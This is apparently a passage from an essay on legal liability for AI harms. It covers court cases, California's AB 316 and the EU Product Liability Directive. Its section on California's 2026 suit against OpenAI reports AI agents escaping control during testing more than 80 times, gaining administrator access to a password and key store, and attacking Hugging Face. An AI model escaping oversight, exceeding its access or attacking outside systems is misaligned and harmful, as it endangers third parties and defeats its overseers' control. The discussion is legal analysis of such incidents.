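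The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplied it. This was an easy case, since the airline chose to run the chatbot and its own customer relied on the answer. Cases are harder to decide when liability depends on what somebody knew, or when several companies contributed to the harm.

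### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trader knew about trades he had no idea were happening. On 19 April 2017, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. It made 13 sales at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly

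309.25 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin

B2C2 sued Quoine for reversing trades that nobody had planned. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, ten bitcoin for one ether. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written that fallback price into his program so that it could keep running when the market was empty. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

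Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had made a mistake about the price. It said that if the traders had met face to face, B2C2 would have realised that no sane buyer would agree to such a price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Legal commentators had pointed out that if this lack of knowledge were enough to uphold the contracts, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake.

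Four of the five judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They refused to rely on an imagined meeting and looked instead at what Boonen knew between writing the program and the sales. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a buyer. They found neither, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have allowed the trades to be undone, because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known that something had gone badly wrong.

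Boonen's knowledge mattered despite his distance from the trades. His program had several layers, and a price passed through a chain of trading strategies before the program quoted it. The judges could still consider what Boonen knew because the program was deterministic, which they defined as always giving the same output for the same input. They added that it could not develop its own responses to changing conditions.

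A learning system can have one of those properties without the other. If a developer fixes a model's parameters and always takes its most likely next word, the model can also give the same output for the same input, but nobody wrote its responses. Boonen's state of mind was useful to the court because he had typed the number ten and could explain why. No engineer could explain the invoice assistant's choice of a credit agency in that way.

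Parts of the ruling would still be useful. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", the majority wrote, so it is enough for a programmer to have had the relevant type of mistake in mind. The court would also consider what the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns later. A company that discovers its trading model profits mainly from other people's errors, and leaves it running for that reason, would be in much the same position as a programmer who had planned to exploit those errors. For learning systems, test results and complaints may often be the only evidence of knowledge a court can find. The ruling is of little help the first time a problem occurs, before anyone has noticed it.

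*Quoine* was also a dispute about whether a contract was binding. Unlike the florist, who had agreed to nothing, the traders had chosen to let software make their contracts and had accepted the risks.

### A vendor that rejects applicants

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a software company, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

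Workday replied that it only sells software and that the federal laws against discrimination do not cover it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, continue. The statutes define an employer to include its "agent", a person or company that acts for it. The agent here would be Workday, not its software. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers give it work that they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether it does that work with people or with AI.

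At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers unaware of the rejections could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor was not liable either, apparently nobody would be. Lin wrote that treating the vendor as an agent closes "the very gap" in liability.

Her example differs from the responsibility gap that worried Matthias because somebody in it clearly deserves blame. The only problem is whether the statute covers that person, and a court or legislature can solve it without settling any philosophical question.

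Lin also explained why most software companies are safe from such claims. If an employer sorts its staff by birthday in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do take part. On this reasoning, a vendor becomes more exposed as its product decides more, which is the opposite of what the argument from distance implies. The seller of the invoice assistant would find it harder than the seller of the old reminder program to argue that its product only applied a rule.

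At this stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling decided less than some summaries suggest. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) opens by saying the court held that Workday "can be held liable" as an agent, though it goes on to explain that Mobley had only made a plausible allegation. The order also says at one point that Workday "does qualify as an agent", which adds to the confusion. Nobody had found that the software discriminated against Mobley, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) noted that month.

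Lin dismissed several of Mobley's claims. Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. He had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted to discriminate, and knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect does not amount to intent. His main surviving claim was for disparate impact, which requires a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. He does not have to prove discriminatory intent at any layer between Workday's engineers and his rejections. In May 2025, Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too, again without deciding whether the software discriminated.

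### A verdict and a settlement

*Benavides v. Tesla*, which reached a verdict, arose from an April 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, looked for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed only the driver, who was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs relied on decisions Tesla had made long before the crash, including letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

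In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault for a crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, which implies total losses of around $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla was further from the crash than the driver, and this reduced its share of the compensation but did not excuse it.

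Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law. If the cap is based on the $43 million in compensation that Tesla owes, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

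*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, which argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction suits learning systems quite well, because people chose the design even if nobody wrote the sentences. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death. Early rulings like Conway's and Lin's therefore support Hilbert's single principle less strongly than a final judgment would.

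### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* over the attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet tested its allegations. Bonta used general laws rather than one written for AI. California has an AI safety law, SB 53, but the state had said that the attack did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

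The complaint's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it was breaking its own policies and going ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

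The claim about misleading statements largely avoids the problem of layers, because people at OpenAI wrote the assurances and a court can compare them with what the company was doing, regardless of why the agents attacked. The nuisance claim depends more on how the testing led to the harm.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In his account, OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous, yet it supervised them poorly and tested them in an environment they could break out of. He also says that these models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible if "foreseeable" refers to the kind of harm. Unpredictable agents, like Bathaee's trading program, need tighter limits on what they can reach. "Entirely" overstates how foreseeable an attack on this scale was, but California probably does not need to prove that anyone could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the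 target.

The complaint is less definite about fault, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign means having seen it, which could amount to recklessness, while missing one suggests negligence. OpenAI's own report contains evidence for both, since staff investigated some incidents and overlooked others.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists several of the incidents in the complaint, including one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. The total would help prove that the July attack was foreseeable only if many of the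 incidents happened before it and OpenAI knew about them. Later incidents are better evidence for a court order requiring the company to change how it tests its models.

Such an order is likely to matter more than the fines, although their size depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be

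80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. California also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes this, saying that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted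 documents.

The complaint about being singled out may be a fair criticism of California's priorities, but it is a weak defence, because OpenAI could have been expected to guard against a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The strength of this argument depends largely on when they identified it. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had announced the attack, so that discovery does not show what the industry knew before July. By early December, news reports had mentioned no reply from OpenAI in court and no ruling.

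### The defence California abolished

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, enacted through AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, as well as evidence that someone else was at fault. If the florist and all the companies were in California, the developer's position would be roughly this:

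| What the developer might say | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The assistant reported her by itself, so we did not cause it." | Barred |
| "Nobody could reasonably have expected it to report a customer." | Allowed |
| "Her bank would have refused the loan anyway." | Allowed |
| "The deployer should not have given it a browser." | Allowed |

The distinction is sensible. Under the formal models of causation, a decision can still be a cause when a machine acts after it, so the barred argument was already weak. Whether the developer could have expected the harm is a legitimate question about its conduct.

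The line may also be hard to enforce. A developer can describe in detail how surprising the assistant's choice was, as evidence about foreseeability, and leave the jury to conclude that the assistant was to blame. Nguyen and colleagues found that many mock jurors wanted to assign some of the fault to an AI. AB 316 does not specify who should bear that share once a defendant can no longer attribute it to the machine, so a judge might have to tell the jurors.

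TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system. *AB 316* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to protect other defences and evidence. The analysis found no defendant who had ever won with the argument the bill would bar. CITED, which supported the bill, agreed that the bill would not make cases easier to prove.

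AB 316 therefore changes less than its reputation might suggest. It may mainly affect what companies say before a trial, since their lawyers can no longer credibly threaten to blame the AI. It does not make anyone strictly liable. It also may not apply to Bonta's lawsuit, because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff there is the State of California.

### Europe's rules on defective products

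The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

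A heating controller that keeps learning about a household after it is sold might, in its second winter, start running the boiler far too hot, so that a pipe bursts and scalds someone. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example could not escape liability by proving that it had not predicted what the lift would learn.

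Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, that was within their control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control, so the maker of a connected heating controller will often keep it for years.

The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

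- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely. This is considerably easier than meeting the usual standard in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact. The manufacturer may rebut every presumption. These rules address the problem of proof that Bathaee and Hilbert both describe, and courts can apply them even if interpretability researchers cannot yet explain the controller.

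A manufacturer still escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control, though countries may restrict this defence. This test is stricter than asking whether the company expected the defect. Emergent misalignment surprised specialists in early 2025, but researchers discovered it by asking a model questions unrelated to its fine-tuning, which any developer could have done earlier. A company might therefore lose this defence even if it was genuinely surprised.

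The directive also treats other people's fault differently from how the jury in *Benavides* did. If a defective car and a careless driver together cause a death, the victim's family can recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the driver. Under such a rule, Tesla would have faced the full compensation of roughly $130 million instead of $43 million, although European courts generally award far less. The rule spares victims from suing everyone in a long chain, but it can leave the manufacturer paying the driver's share if the driver has no money. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

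The directive would not help the florist, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and a refused business loan is a purely economic loss. Hugging Face could not use it either, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI never put its research model on the market.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

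In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties pushed to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI for its misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### Should makers pay for what they could not foresee?

Critics of strict liability say that it punishes companies for harm they could not have prevented, and Bathaee doubts that it leads anyone to take more precautions. CITED gave the usual reply when it supported AB 316, writing that "those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks".

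Most of these rules compensate victims rather than punish companies. Under the European directive, a manufacturer pays for the victim's loss without any finding of wrongdoing. Punitive damages and criminal convictions do punish, and it would be unfair to impose either for a harm that a careful company could not have foreseen. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, with strict liability among his claims, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. Five weeks later he led the brief against Tesla's punitive damages. The two positions can be reconciled, because a state can want victims compensated without wanting companies punished as well.

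The argument about precautions overlooks what a company can know about its product as a whole. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million heating controllers and expects ten of them, it cannot say which, to injure someone in a year. If each injury costs €20,000, the cost per controller is

10 × €20,000 / 1,000,000 = €0.20

The manufacturer can add twenty cents to the price or buy insurance. It also has a reason to look for ways to reduce the ten injuries, to leave out a feature that causes them, or to sell fewer controllers for dangerous uses. Without such a rule, ten families would bear losses that the other buyers could have shared at almost no cost.

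The objection is much stronger when one fault can affect every customer at once. Imagine a flaw in a shared model that has a one in 100,000 chance each year of injuring someone in all million homes. The average cost is still twenty cents per controller:

(1 / 100,000) × €20 billion / 1,000,000 = €0.20

But if such a failure happens, the damages would be €20 billion. A small manufacturer would go bankrupt and most of the victims would get nothing. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium, because nobody has seen enough of these failures to know whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. A liability rule alone cannot compensate victims when the company doesn't have the money, though compulsory insurance or a common fund might help.

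The principle that those who profit should pay is also not enough to determine who should compensate the florist, because several parties profit. The developer earns fees from the invoice assistant, the deployer sells more accounting software, and the wholesaler gets its money sooner. It makes more sense to start with whoever can most cheaply reduce the risk or spread its cost. That is usually the developer for behavior a model learns in training, and the deployer for an unrestricted browser. The bookkeeper should seldom be first, since she can do little about either.

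Strict liability also makes careful companies pay for accidents that a negligence rule would leave with the victims. Careful companies should have fewer accidents than careless rivals, so care still saves them money. But if customers and courts cannot tell a blameless accident from a careless one, a company that pays for both may see little point in finding out which it was. The florist would get her money but might never learn why the assistant reported her. Strict liability therefore works better alongside a duty to investigate and disclose what went wrong.
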